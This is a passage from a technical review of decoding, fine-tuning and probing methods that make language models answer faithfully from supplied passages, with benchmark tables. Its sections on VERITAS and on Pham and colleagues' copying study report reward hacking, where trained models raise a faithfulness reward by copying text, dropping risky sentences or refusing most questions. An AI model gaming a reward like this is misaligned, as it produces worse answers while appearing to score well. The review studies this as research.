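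Tao and Agrawal want to prevent what they call neutral regression, in which adding an uninformative passage causes a model to lose a correct answer. In one example, the question is when the United States normalized relations with China. Without the passage, the model correctly answers January 1, 1979. The passage mentions only an announcement in 1978, and with it, ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all produce 1978, while No-Worse CAD still produces the correct date. The problem also affects a large model, GPT-5.2, which lost correct answers when Tao and Agrawal added such passages. They couldn't run No-Worse CAD on it because OpenAI doesn't expose the logits.

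Keeping a date that the passage doesn't give can make the answer more accurate, but not more faithful to the passage. The same rule also keeps false memories if the model is confident in them. In the invented Irish example, the divergence is 0.19 and 1922 leads by more than 0.8 without the passage, so No-Worse CAD answers 1922. A lower divergence threshold wouldn't help, because step 2 would then apply, and 1922 still leads by 0.15 with the passage.

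This also limits what the method can gain from conflicts. In Tao and Agrawal's tests, only 1 to 2% of tokens came from the contrastive step, and the rest came from one of the two ordinary distributions. On 100 NQ-Swap questions, No-Worse CAD scored 51%, compared with 52% for ordinary decoding with the passage. Tao and Agrawal report gains of 7 to 42 points, but these are over other contrastive decoders. They also chose the questions for those tests to expose regressions, and used the same questions to set the thresholds. Lee and colleagues retuned the divergence threshold and found gains over plain sampling of 0.3 points on edited passages and 0.1 on ordinary ones.

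### Accept-or-Repair

AdaCAD, COIECD and No-Worse CAD all decide token by token, using the model's own probabilities. Lee and colleagues' Accept-or-Repair (October 2026) waits for a complete answer and compares it with the passage. For short answers it works as follows:

1. The model samples an answer from the standard prompt.
2. A support test lowercases the answer and the passage, strips punctuation and articles, and looks for the answer in the passage as an unbroken run of whole words. If it is there, the procedure returns the answer unchanged. "Yes" and "no" pass automatically.
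3. If the answer fails, the model answers the question again without the passage, to show what it remembers.
4. The model generates a replacement with CAD. If the replacement passes the support test, the procedure returns it.
5. Otherwise the model tries once more with Instructive Decoding, which applies the CAD formula to a different pair of prompts. Both contain the passage, but one tells the model to ignore it.
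6. If neither repair passes, the procedure returns the first one that gives an answer other than the remembered one, and failing that, the original answer.

Lee and colleagues call the ban on remembered answers a memory veto. For short answers, it matters only in the last step, because an unsupported answer can't pass the earlier steps. It has more effect in multiple-choice tests, where the support test accepts an option only if the passage contains that option's wording and no other option's. If the remembered option shares fewer words with the passage than another option does, the veto blocks the remembered option's letter while the model generates repairs. On the fossil question, Qwen3-14B chose the bone from memory, and CAD chose it too. With that letter blocked, CAD chose the mineral.

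Lee and colleagues tuned each decoder once, on development questions, and kept its setting fixed across models. These are the averages for six models, with accuracy for FaithEval and F1 for the rest:

| Method | NQ-Swap | FaithEval | Edited passages, average | NQ, unedited | SQuAD | HotpotQA | Ordinary passages, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 56.9 | 63.6 | 60.3 | 76.0 | 84.5 | 63.5 | 74.7 |
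| CAD | 62.4 | 73.7 | 68.1 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 61.4 | 65.5 | 63.4 | 75.6 | 85.5 | 63.2 | 74.8 |
| COIECD | 62.2 | 73.7 | 68.0 | 72.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 | 72.8 |
| No-Worse CAD | 57.3 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 76.0 | 84.5 | 63.7 | 74.8 |
| CAD against a random passage | 61.0 | 71.1 | 66.1 | 75.4 | 85.3 | 62.5 | 74.4 |
| Instructive Decoding | 64.3 | 67.8 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 85.6 | 63.6 | 74.7 |
| CAD with strict prompt | 64.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 84.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 |
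| Accept-or-Repair | 65.2 | 80.4 | 72.8 | 78.2 | 87.5 | 65.2 | 77.0 |

CAD gains 7.8 points on edited passages but loses 2.1 on ordinary ones. Accept-or-Repair gains 12.5 points on edited passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, and no other method in the table improves significantly on both. Accept-or-Repair turned 4 of the 24,639 correct first answers on ordinary passages into errors.

On ordinary passages, CAD loses 3.4 points on answers that the passage supported and gains 1.3 points on answers that it didn't, for a net loss of 2.1 points. Checking first helps because CAD then replaces only the unsupported answers, which avoids the loss, keeps the gain, and raises the average to 76.0. The score on edited passages barely changes. The same check improved every decoder in the table and made stronger contrasts usable, because they no longer changed answers that were already right.

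The contrast still contributes to the gain. When Lee and colleagues drew the repairs from the strict prompt instead, the gain on NQ-Swap fell from 8.3 points to 4.2. Telling the model that its answer didn't occur in the passage worked worse, because the model repeated the rejected answer 45% of the time.

On most FaithEval questions, by contrast, no option passes the support test, so much of the improvement there comes from the veto. Adding the veto to plain sampling raised accuracy from 63.6% to 74.5%. Lee and colleagues also added it to every other method in the table, and Accept-or-Repair still led by at least 2.5 points in the average of the two groups.

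### Choosing which answers to repair

The support test is crude, and a model's own confidence or a trained classifier might seem a better guide. Lee and colleagues compared several ways to choose which answers CAD should replace, with each replacing the same number. Answer probability flags the answers that the model found least likely. The self-check asks the model whether the passage supports its answer. The entailment model is a separate classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Changes in F1 from plain sampling were:

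| Answers replaced | NQ-Swap | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| All | +5.5 | −2.1 |
| Lowest answer probability | +4.2 | +0.2 |
| Least raised by adding the passage | +4.8 | −0.8 |
| Lowest self-check score | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| Lowest entailment score | +3.7 | −0.2 |
| Failed support test | +5.9 | +1.3 |

On NQ-Swap, the support test caught 99.5% of the first answers that repeated the pre-edit answer. Answer probability, the self-check and the entailment model caught only 54 to 55%. A model can assign high probability to a memorized answer and also wrongly label it as supported by the passage.

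However, NQ-Swap suits word matching unusually well. Its edited passages no longer contain the original answer, so a memorized answer is almost certain to fail the test. A real passage may contain both the old answer and the new one. If it reports that a price rose from $10 to $12, a model that remembers $10 will pass. In 7 to 21% of Lee and colleagues' ordinary examples, depending on the task, the passage also contained a wrong answer that the model had given from memory, yet Accept-or-Repair still scored highest on every task. But those passages agree with common knowledge more often than an updated price list would.

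The gains are also smaller when a language model judges the answers. On the short-answer tasks, Accept-or-Repair gained an average of 5.3 points of F1, but only 2.1 and 3.4 points under two judges that accept paraphrases. On ordinary passages, it gained 0.3 points under one judge, and the reported averages imply a loss of about 0.3 under the other. The 2.3-point improvement in the main table therefore seems to come largely from matching the reference's wording more closely. CAD still lost 3.8 and 2.7 points on ordinary passages under the two judges.

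Accept-or-Repair works only for short answers and single sentences. In a sentence, every word must occur in the passage, apart from function words and words from the question. This requirement raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 64.9% to 73.3%. A faithful summary would fail it, because summaries paraphrase and combine facts from several places. A refusal would normally fail too, even when the passage doesn't answer the question, because "I don't know" counts as unsupported and the procedure will look for a replacement. Lee and colleagues didn't test questions that the passage doesn't answer. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object more broadly, in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, that contrastive methods override correct answers from the model's memory when the passage is wrong.

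### Why CAD fails in one comparison and works in another

In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, CAD lowers scores even on tests made of conflicts, where it should do best. These are Gao and colleagues' F1 scores:

| Model | Decoding | FaithEval | ConFiQA QA | ConFiQA MR | ConFiQA MC | SQuAD with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ordinary | 66.9 | 58.5 | 50.3 | 28.0 | 64.5 |
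| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | CAD | 59.4 | 48.3 | 40.0 | 16.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | COIECD | 56.1 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 28.5 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AdaCAD | 61.4 | 55.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | ordinary | 55.5 | 72.5 | 66.1 | 59.6 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | CAD | 57.0 | 71.0 | 64.8 | 57.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | COIECD | 66.6 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | AdaCAD | 67.3 | 76.9 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 72.6 |
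| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | ordinary | 68.8 | 58.5 | 37.8 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | CAD | 68.9 | 53.5 | 27.5 | 16.7 | 51.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | COIECD | 64.4 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 26.1 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | AdaCAD | 68.4 | 58.2 | 39.6 | 33.7 | 61.6 |

On ConFiQA's multi-conflict questions, CAD lowers Llama's score from 28.0 to 16.0. In Lee and colleagues' tests on ConFiQA, however, CAD raised the average score of six models from 63.1 to 66.6. Llama also loses about 10 points on single-fact questions, so having several counterfactuals isn't the main reason for the difference.

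One possible explanation is the contrast strength, α. Gao and colleagues fixed it at 0.9 and used greedy decoding. Lee and colleagues tuned it, which gave 1 for sampling and 0.5 for greedy decoding. With greedy decoding at 0.5, CAD raised the overall averages of both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by about 4 points. Under greedy decoding, the strength can matter a lot. On the unedited passages of TriviaQA, another question set, Wang and colleagues' Llama-3-8B scored 85.7% without contrast, 79.6% with CAD at α = 0.25 and 40.2% at α = 1. But on NQ-Swap, the same model rose from 47.8% to 77.9% at α = 1, so a strong contrast with greedy decoding doesn't necessarily fail on conflicts.

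Answer format probably accounts for part of the rest, as it did with opinion prompts. Lee and colleagues stopped the model after 48 tokens and scored only the first line, whereas Gao and colleagues allowed 128 tokens. Once an answer is complete, the model is likely to stop with or without the passage, so CAD doesn't boost stopping, but it strongly boosts a continuation full of details from the passage. The answer can then run on, as it did with the CN Tower, which lowers both its EM and F1 scores. Neither paper tests this explanation. Gao and colleagues report CAD at only one strength, so their results are weak evidence about how much a well-tuned decoding rule can do.

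## Fine-tuning with rewards for faithful answers

A decoding rule has to correct the model's choices in every answer. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights so that the model follows the passage more often with an ordinary prompt and ordinary decoding.

Training can also make a model less faithful to the text it is given. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with good responses. Gao and colleagues cite a finding by Goyal, Baek and colleagues (*Context-Parametric Inversion*, 2024) that this step can make a model rely less on the text in its prompt. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few responses in three instruction-tuning datasets depended on text supplied by the user. This is a likely cause, since a model trained on such data may learn to give that text less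 weight. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) proposes putting a relevant passage before each response during training, to train the model to answer from text rather than from memory. Most methods aimed at faithfulness go further and train the model on comparisons between better and worse answers.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to knowledge conflicts. The researchers created the ConFiQA questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and wrote two answers to each. In one example, the passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question is who is head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. In the faithful answer, reasoning from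 the passages leads to Komšić, and in the "stubborn" answer, reasoning from the real facts leads to Charles III.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Let p be an answer's probability under the model in training, and p₀ its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, both with the passage and question in the prompt. Then

margin = β × (log [p(faithful) / p₀(faithful)] − log [p(stubborn) / p₀(stubborn)])

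loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−margin))]

where β regulates how far the model moves from the original. Before training both ratios are 1, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the faithful answer and halves that of the stubborn one, then at β = 1 the margin is log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22. The pairs are ready in advance, so the model doesn't have to generate anything during training.

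Bi and colleagues counted how often a response gave the passage's answer without negating it or giving the original answer. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, the share of such responses rose from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B and from 35.8% to 69.7% for Llama-3-8B. On TruthfulQA, which tests factual knowledge without passages, scores changed by no more than a point on average.

Bi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the faithful answers alone, which raised Qwen2-7B's share only to 24.8%, and they concluded that the comparison with a stubborn answer is essential. Results in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on this. After that team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 10,000 correct short answers from their own data, its EM on ConFiQA rose from 49.2% to 65.1%, compared with 66.3% for Context-DPO. The data differ, but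 the near-zero effect in Bi and colleagues' test may be due more to how they ran the training than to the lack of pairs.

Si and colleagues also found that Context-DPO lowered accuracy on FaithEval, the multiple-choice test with counterfactual passages, from 52.0% to 37.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 56.1% to 45.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. On four ordinary question sets with noisy retrieved passages, accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test Context-DPO extensively in ordinary RAG.

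### Scoring sampled answers

Reinforcement learning works with answers that the model itself produces during training. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats these steps:

1. The model samples a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group.
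4. An update to the weights makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If R_i is the reward of answer i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose a model answers the Irish question four times, once with 1971 and three times with 1922, and only 1971 earns a reward of 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the faithful answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four answers are 1922, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore only strengthen behavior that the model already shows some of the time.

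Two devices limit how far the model changes. Let w be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model sampled the answer. In the standard form, training maximizes, for each token,

min(w × A, clip(w) × A) − β × KL

where clip(w) keeps w within a narrow band around 1, so that one batch can't change the model much. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the original model.

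Si and colleagues' method, CANOE, trains models with GRPO and needs no human labels. They took about 30,000 facts from Wikidata, had GPT-4o write passages and questions around them, and built 10,000 training examples. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require the model to chain two to four facts, some come mixed with passages for other questions, and some are counterfactual. The counterfactual examples matter because the model can't earn the reward on them by answering from memory. When they replaced these with factual examples, Llama-3-8B's average EM on short answers fell from 67.7% to 62.6%.

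For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. It earns one point if the short answer matches the reference answer and one for using the required format. The third point is for the long answer, which is harder to check. The program replaces the passage with the long answer, asks the model the question again, and awards the point if the model gets it right. This check would miss an invented detail next to the right answer and would pass a long answer that merely repeats the passage.

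CANOE still improved long answers. MiniCheck, a factuality checker, found no unsupported statements in 74.4% of Llama-3-8B's news summaries, up from 64.2% before CANOE training. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 74.6% on FaithEval and from 44.8% to 51.7% on the four ordinary question sets. The average gain over 11 tasks was 22.6 points when short answers had to match the reference exactly and 16.2 when they only had to contain it, so some of the gain came from answer format.

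Without the third reward, training damaged long answers. The model copied fragments of the passage even when the task was to write a summary, and its quality rating from GPT-4o dropped to 23.5 out of 100, compared with 64.3 for the untrained model.

Gao and colleagues compared trained methods in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, using ConFiQA's training questions for all of them. ParamMute, also in the comparison, combines training with changes to the model's internal activity. These are the EM scores, in percent:

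| Model | Training | FaithEval | ConFiQA QA | ConFiQA MR | ConFiQA MC | SQuAD with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 53.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 22.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Context-DPO | 53.7 | 76.7 | 66.9 | 67.7 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | CANOE | 56.3 | 77.7 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ParamMute | 56.2 | 73.2 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
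| Qwen3-8B | none | 23.8 | 64.2 | 55.1 | 50.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Context-DPO | 24.0 | 63.9 | 55.0 | 50.1 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | CANOE | 60.2 | 86.5 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | ParamMute | 58.2 | 83.7 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 52.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | none | 37.7 | 44.0 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Context-DPO | 31.8 | 52.7 | 31.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | CANOE | 44.9 | 90.7 | 81.9 | 85.7 | 42.5 |
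| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | ParamMute | 45.2 | 91.2 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 43.8 |

Training Qwen3-8B with Context-DPO changed its score by no more than 0.3 points on any test. The same method tripled the score of the older Qwen2-7B in the paper that introduced it, so the most likely explanation is that this training run barely changed the weights, perhaps because the updates were too small. The Qwen3-8B result is therefore poor evidence against training on pairs.

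Much of what models learned from CANOE seems to be specific to the kind of question and answer they trained on. CANOE raised scores by 22 to 73 points on ConFiQA, which resembles the training questions, but by only 4 to 9 on SQuAD with conflicts. On FaithEval, it raised Qwen3-8B's EM by 36 points but its F1 by only 15, and it raised Mistral's EM by 7 points while lowering its F1 by almost 5.

### Rewarding reasoning and the use of evidence

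A model can reach the right answer without making proper use of what it retrieved. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in Search-R1, a model that writes down its thoughts, searches, reads the results, and repeats until it can answer. Its developers rewarded it only for correct final answers. The paper used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the thoughts after each search drew properly on the results. The judge accepted 68.5% of them on Natural Questions and 56.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts.

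A second version of Search-R1 also earned a reward for correct formatting. Its average EM over seven question sets was slightly higher (43.6% against 43.1%), but only 36.3% of its thoughts were faithful, compared with 60.8%. It often searched again without discussing the documents it had just received.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues' remedy, VERITAS, adds a small reward for faithful thoughts, with a weight of 0.05 against 1 for a correct answer. They trained with PPO, an older method related to GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. The share of faithful thoughts rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and average EM from 43.1% to 44.7%. To keep costs down, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate Claude's judgments gave the rewards. The same model measured faithfulness, so some of that gain may come from fitting the way it judges.

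The timing of the faithfulness reward also mattered. When it was used from the start, 76.6% of thoughts passed, but EM was only 43.3%. Zhou, Feng and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. They avoided it by rewarding only answer correctness during the first pass through the training data, then phasing in the faithfulness reward. "Hacking" may be too strong a word, since 43.3% is no worse than Search-R1 achieved without any faithfulness reward.

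Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, do without a judge and reward an answer for being more likely with the evidence than without it. Contrastive decoding makes a similar comparison for each token during generation, whereas CTRL-RAG makes it for whole responses during training. It still counts as an external method, because it takes only output probabilities from the model. For a response y to question q,

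E(y) = log p(y | q, all documents) − log p(y | q, all documents except d)

where d is the supporting document whose removal lowers the response's probability most. The training data must therefore mark which documents support the answer. The reward is E(y) / √T, where T is the number of tokens, if E(y) exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Without the division, the model soon produced long, repetitive responses that ran to the length limit. Dividing by T itself slowed learning too much.

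The invented probabilities from the discussion of CAD illustrate this reward. The answer "1971" is 20 times as likely with the passage as without it, so E is log 20, or 3.0. For "1922", E is −0.5, so the reward is 0. On the basketball question, the wrong answer "two" also gets a reward of 3.0, while the right answer "111" gets 0 because the model already gave it a high probability without the passage. Tan and colleagues' combined reward rescales this score within each group and multiplies it by 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. Both "two" and "111" then get 0. Real responses also contain reasoning and references to documents, which are much more likely when the documents are present, so most correct responses probably get some reward.

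Tan and colleagues tested this reward on PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to keep models from answering from memory. All the models had the same initial fine-tuning. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 86.7% after training on correct answers, 85.8% after training on correct citations, 88.1% with the likelihood reward and 89.4% with the combined reward. Without reasoning, the likelihood and correct-answer rewards tied at 76.6%. Across two models, each tested with and without reasoning, the likelihood reward's lead over the correct-answer reward ranged from 0 to 3.6 points. They note that their reward can penalize a true answer when the document is wrong.

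### How copying raises the reward

A long answer has no single reference to match, so a natural reward is the share of its sentences that a checker finds supported. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that a model can raise this reward by copying from the passages. They count a sentence as copied if at least half its words lie in runs of five or more words that match the passages exactly, and as authored otherwise. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that pass the checker, and s_a the share of authored sentences that pass, the reward is

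R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

Suppose the checker accepts 85% of the sentences a model writes itself and 96% of the sentences it copies. A model that copies 40% of its sentences gets an average reward of 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.894. If it copies 70%, the reward rises to 0.927, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable than before.

These invented rates are close to what Pham and colleagues observed. On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, the checker rejected Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences 3.7 times as often as its copied ones. The gap doesn't depend on the checker, since human annotators marked 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones in RAGTruth as unsupported.

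Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximize the reward in several ways. In their results on ASQA, copying is the share of words, not sentences, that lie in matching runs. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts on the basis of the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All columns except length are percentages:

| Training | Reward | EM | Length in words | Copied words | Refusals | Empty sentences |
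|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
| DPO, pairs with similar copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but copying nearly doubled and answers shrank from 74 words to 14. Copying probably doesn't explain the whole rise in reward, because in the invented case even a fully copied answer would earn only 0.96. The model must also have learned to leave out risky sentences.

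The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the share of empty sentences rose. The copy penalty subtracts the copied share multiplied by the gap s_c − s_a. This roughly cancels the second term of the formula and leaves s_a, which a model can raise by writing sentences that are hard for the checker to reject. The model declined 64.5% of the questions and still earned a reward of 92.0%, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals.

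Copying can be useful, since a copied sentence agrees with its source and a lawyer looking for a contract clause may want the exact wording. Pham and colleagues accept that ordinary faithfulness rewards suit such uses, and they cite work by Long and colleagues (2026) that trains models to copy more to reduce hallucination. But on ASQA, the copied answers contained less of the information needed to answer the questions, and exact match (EM) fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

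GRPO can't correct this by itself because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It makes a copied sentence more likely if the answer scores high, and a well-supported authored sentence less likely if the answer scores low. Of the sentences in Pham and colleagues' samples whose probability GRPO would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, along with 58.8% of the empty ones and 75.5% of the authored ones that were informative and supported.

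### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied or empty, or if the checker's probability that the passages support it is 0.5 or less. Otherwise, with p as that probability,

credit = 1 − log p / log 0.5

A sentence with p = 0.6 gets a credit of 0.26 and one with p = 0.9 gets 0.85, so training favors sentences that the checker accepts with confidence. ASC then applies GRPO's advantage formula to the credits of all the sentences in the group's answers, instead of to the rewards of whole answers. Each token is assigned the advantage of its sentence.

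In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, an answer has a copied sentence, an empty sentence and an authored sentence that is supported. All three pass the checker, so the answer gets the full reward and GRPO gives each sentence an advantage of 0.5, while ASC gives the authored sentence 1.0 and the other two −1.0.

For the main comparison, they trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on two question sets and tested them on those and three others. The sentence reward in the table below also scores sentences separately, but it accepts copied and empty ones and gives every sentence that passes the checker the same credit. Gemma-4-31B, which played no part in training, judged the errors. These are Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five sets:

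| Training | Authored sentences with errors (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.17 | 28.1 | 27.9 | 4.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.03 | 27.2 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.16 | 30.9 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 0.2 |

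With the copy penalty, the model had the lowest error rate because it declined most of the questions. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC cut the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported sentences the model wrote itself by a median of 46%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average error rate was slightly lower with the sentence reward (10.7%) than with ASC (10.9%), but the model copied 43% of its words with the sentence reward and 25% with ASC.

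Both tests for worthless sentences help. When Pham and colleagues removed the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than it had before training. Removing the test for empty sentences raised the model's error rate on ExpertQA, one of the datasets kept out of training, from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one than Gemma did. On 250 questions from ELI5, which asks for plain explanations, they marked 33.2% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's sentences as unsupported and 24.8% after ASC, a drop of about a quarter. When Gemma judged the same model on the same question set, error rates fell by 38%. The answers became more reliable but not clearly better overall, since two language models that compared whole answers preferred ASC's version 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, counting ties as half. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original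 in 12.

ASC's copy test checks only for matching words, so it counts a close paraphrase as authored. A model could in principle exploit this, although near-copies became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations. ASC also gives no credit for declining to answer, and Qwen3.5-9B almost stopped declining. On questions that the passages don't answer, the judge preferred the original model's refusals.

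## The case for looking inside: probing hidden states for knowledge conflicts

Prompts, decoding rules and rewards can make answers agree with the passage more often, but the experiments behind them rarely explain why a model failed on a particular question. When Qwen3-8B answered 1922 to the Irish question, its attention heads may never have carried the date 1971 to the place where it wrote the answer, or the date may have arrived but the model's memory outweighed it. Both failures produce the same answer, but the first requires the model to attend more to the passage, while suppressing memory would make more sense for the second.

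*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (Gao et al., Findings of the ACL, July 2026) starts from this gap and argues that external methods have no reliable way to assess how a conflict arises. Such methods correlate a change in the prompt, the decoding rule or the reward with better answers, but they don't identify the cause of the conflict. Gao and colleagues think this is why external methods are brittle and need a lot of data. Their case depends on two claims that need separate evidence, first that hidden states show when a passage contradicts the model's memory, and second that reading this signal makes a system more faithful.

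### Earlier signs of conflict in hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. The simplest probes use logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability. If h is the hidden state and w the list of weights, then

P(conflict) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + w_d h_d)))

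Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained such probes on Llama-3-8B with questions from NQ-Swap. The residual stream is the hidden state that each layer adds to. For each question, the model read a passage that either supported or contradicted its remembered answer. The probe had to tell which kind of passage the model had read, using the hidden state at the last prompt token, just before the model began to answer. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

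In the early layers the probe did no better than guessing. Its accuracy began to climb around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14, then declined slightly. Zhao and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the model would go on to give the passage's answer or the one from memory. This probe's accuracy peaked later, at around layers 16 and 17, so they suggest that the model chooses a source after it has registered the conflict. From about layer 20 to layer 30, a few large numbers dominated the hidden state more strongly when the model used the passage than when it used memory. A follow-up from the same group, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), repeats the conflict probe and again finds the signal in the middle layers.

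These probes may have learned something other than conflict with memory. Swapping an entity can make a passage inconsistent with itself, as in the edited text on Ireland, and a probe that detects inconsistent passages would also score well. The poor accuracy in early layers doesn't rule this out, because the last token of a prompt is usually a fixed piece of the template. Its hidden state contains little about the passage until attention has brought the information there. A classifier trained on the text of the same passages would have shown how well the wording alone predicts the conflict labels, but Zhao and colleagues didn't include one.

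Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Knowledge Checking in Retrieval-augmented Generation*, did compare hidden states with other signals. They defined four checks for a RAG system: whether the model knows the answer already, whether a passage helps when it doesn't, whether a passage helps when it does, and whether a passage contradicts what it knows. For each check they trained two classifiers on the hidden state of the last input token in the final layer of Mistral-7B. One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions along which the examples differ most, then applies logistic regression to each hidden state's position along them. The other is a small contrastive network, which learns to move examples of the same kind together and examples of different kinds apart. These are the accuracies, in percent:

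| Method | Answer known | Passage helpful, answer unknown | Passage helpful, answer known | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 47 | 55 | 56 | 50 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 49 | 68 | 68 | 41 |
| Lowest token probability | 69 | 62 | 60 | 50 |
| PCA on hidden states | 75 | 79 | 81 | 91 |
| Contrastive network on hidden states | 78 | 81 | 85 | 95 |

For the contradiction check, Zeng and colleagues used 1,146 questions that Mistral-7B answered correctly from memory, each with a supporting passage and a contradicting one. They trained the classifiers on 114 of these pairs and tested them on the rest. On Llama-2-7B, the same two classifiers reached 96% and 97%.

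Part of the 40-point gap comes from a weak baseline. When asked directly, the model called almost every passage consistent with its internal knowledge, so its 50% score reflects a bias toward that answer. The prompts gave the passage without the question and included at most three solved examples, whereas the classifiers were trained on 114 labelled pairs.

The probability baseline is also better than it looks. Zeng and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.33 to 0.39 for probability measures on this check and conclude that probabilities differ little between supporting and contradicting passages. But AUROCs this far below 0.5 mean that the model was usually more confident after reading the contradicting passage, so reversing the score would give AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.67. The classifiers still do far better, though they may have partly learned to recognize the style of ChatGPT, which wrote the contradicting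 passages.

Zeng and colleagues then used the classifiers to filter passages. They chose 1,000 questions that Mistral-7B could answer and added misleading passages to the database it searched. Its accuracy was 97% without retrieval and 29% with it. Removing the passages that the contrastive classifier labeled unhelpful or contradictory raised accuracy to 73%, while filtering by step-by-step prompting raised it only to 30%. On questions without added misleading passages, filtering with the classifier raised accuracy from 24% to 32%.

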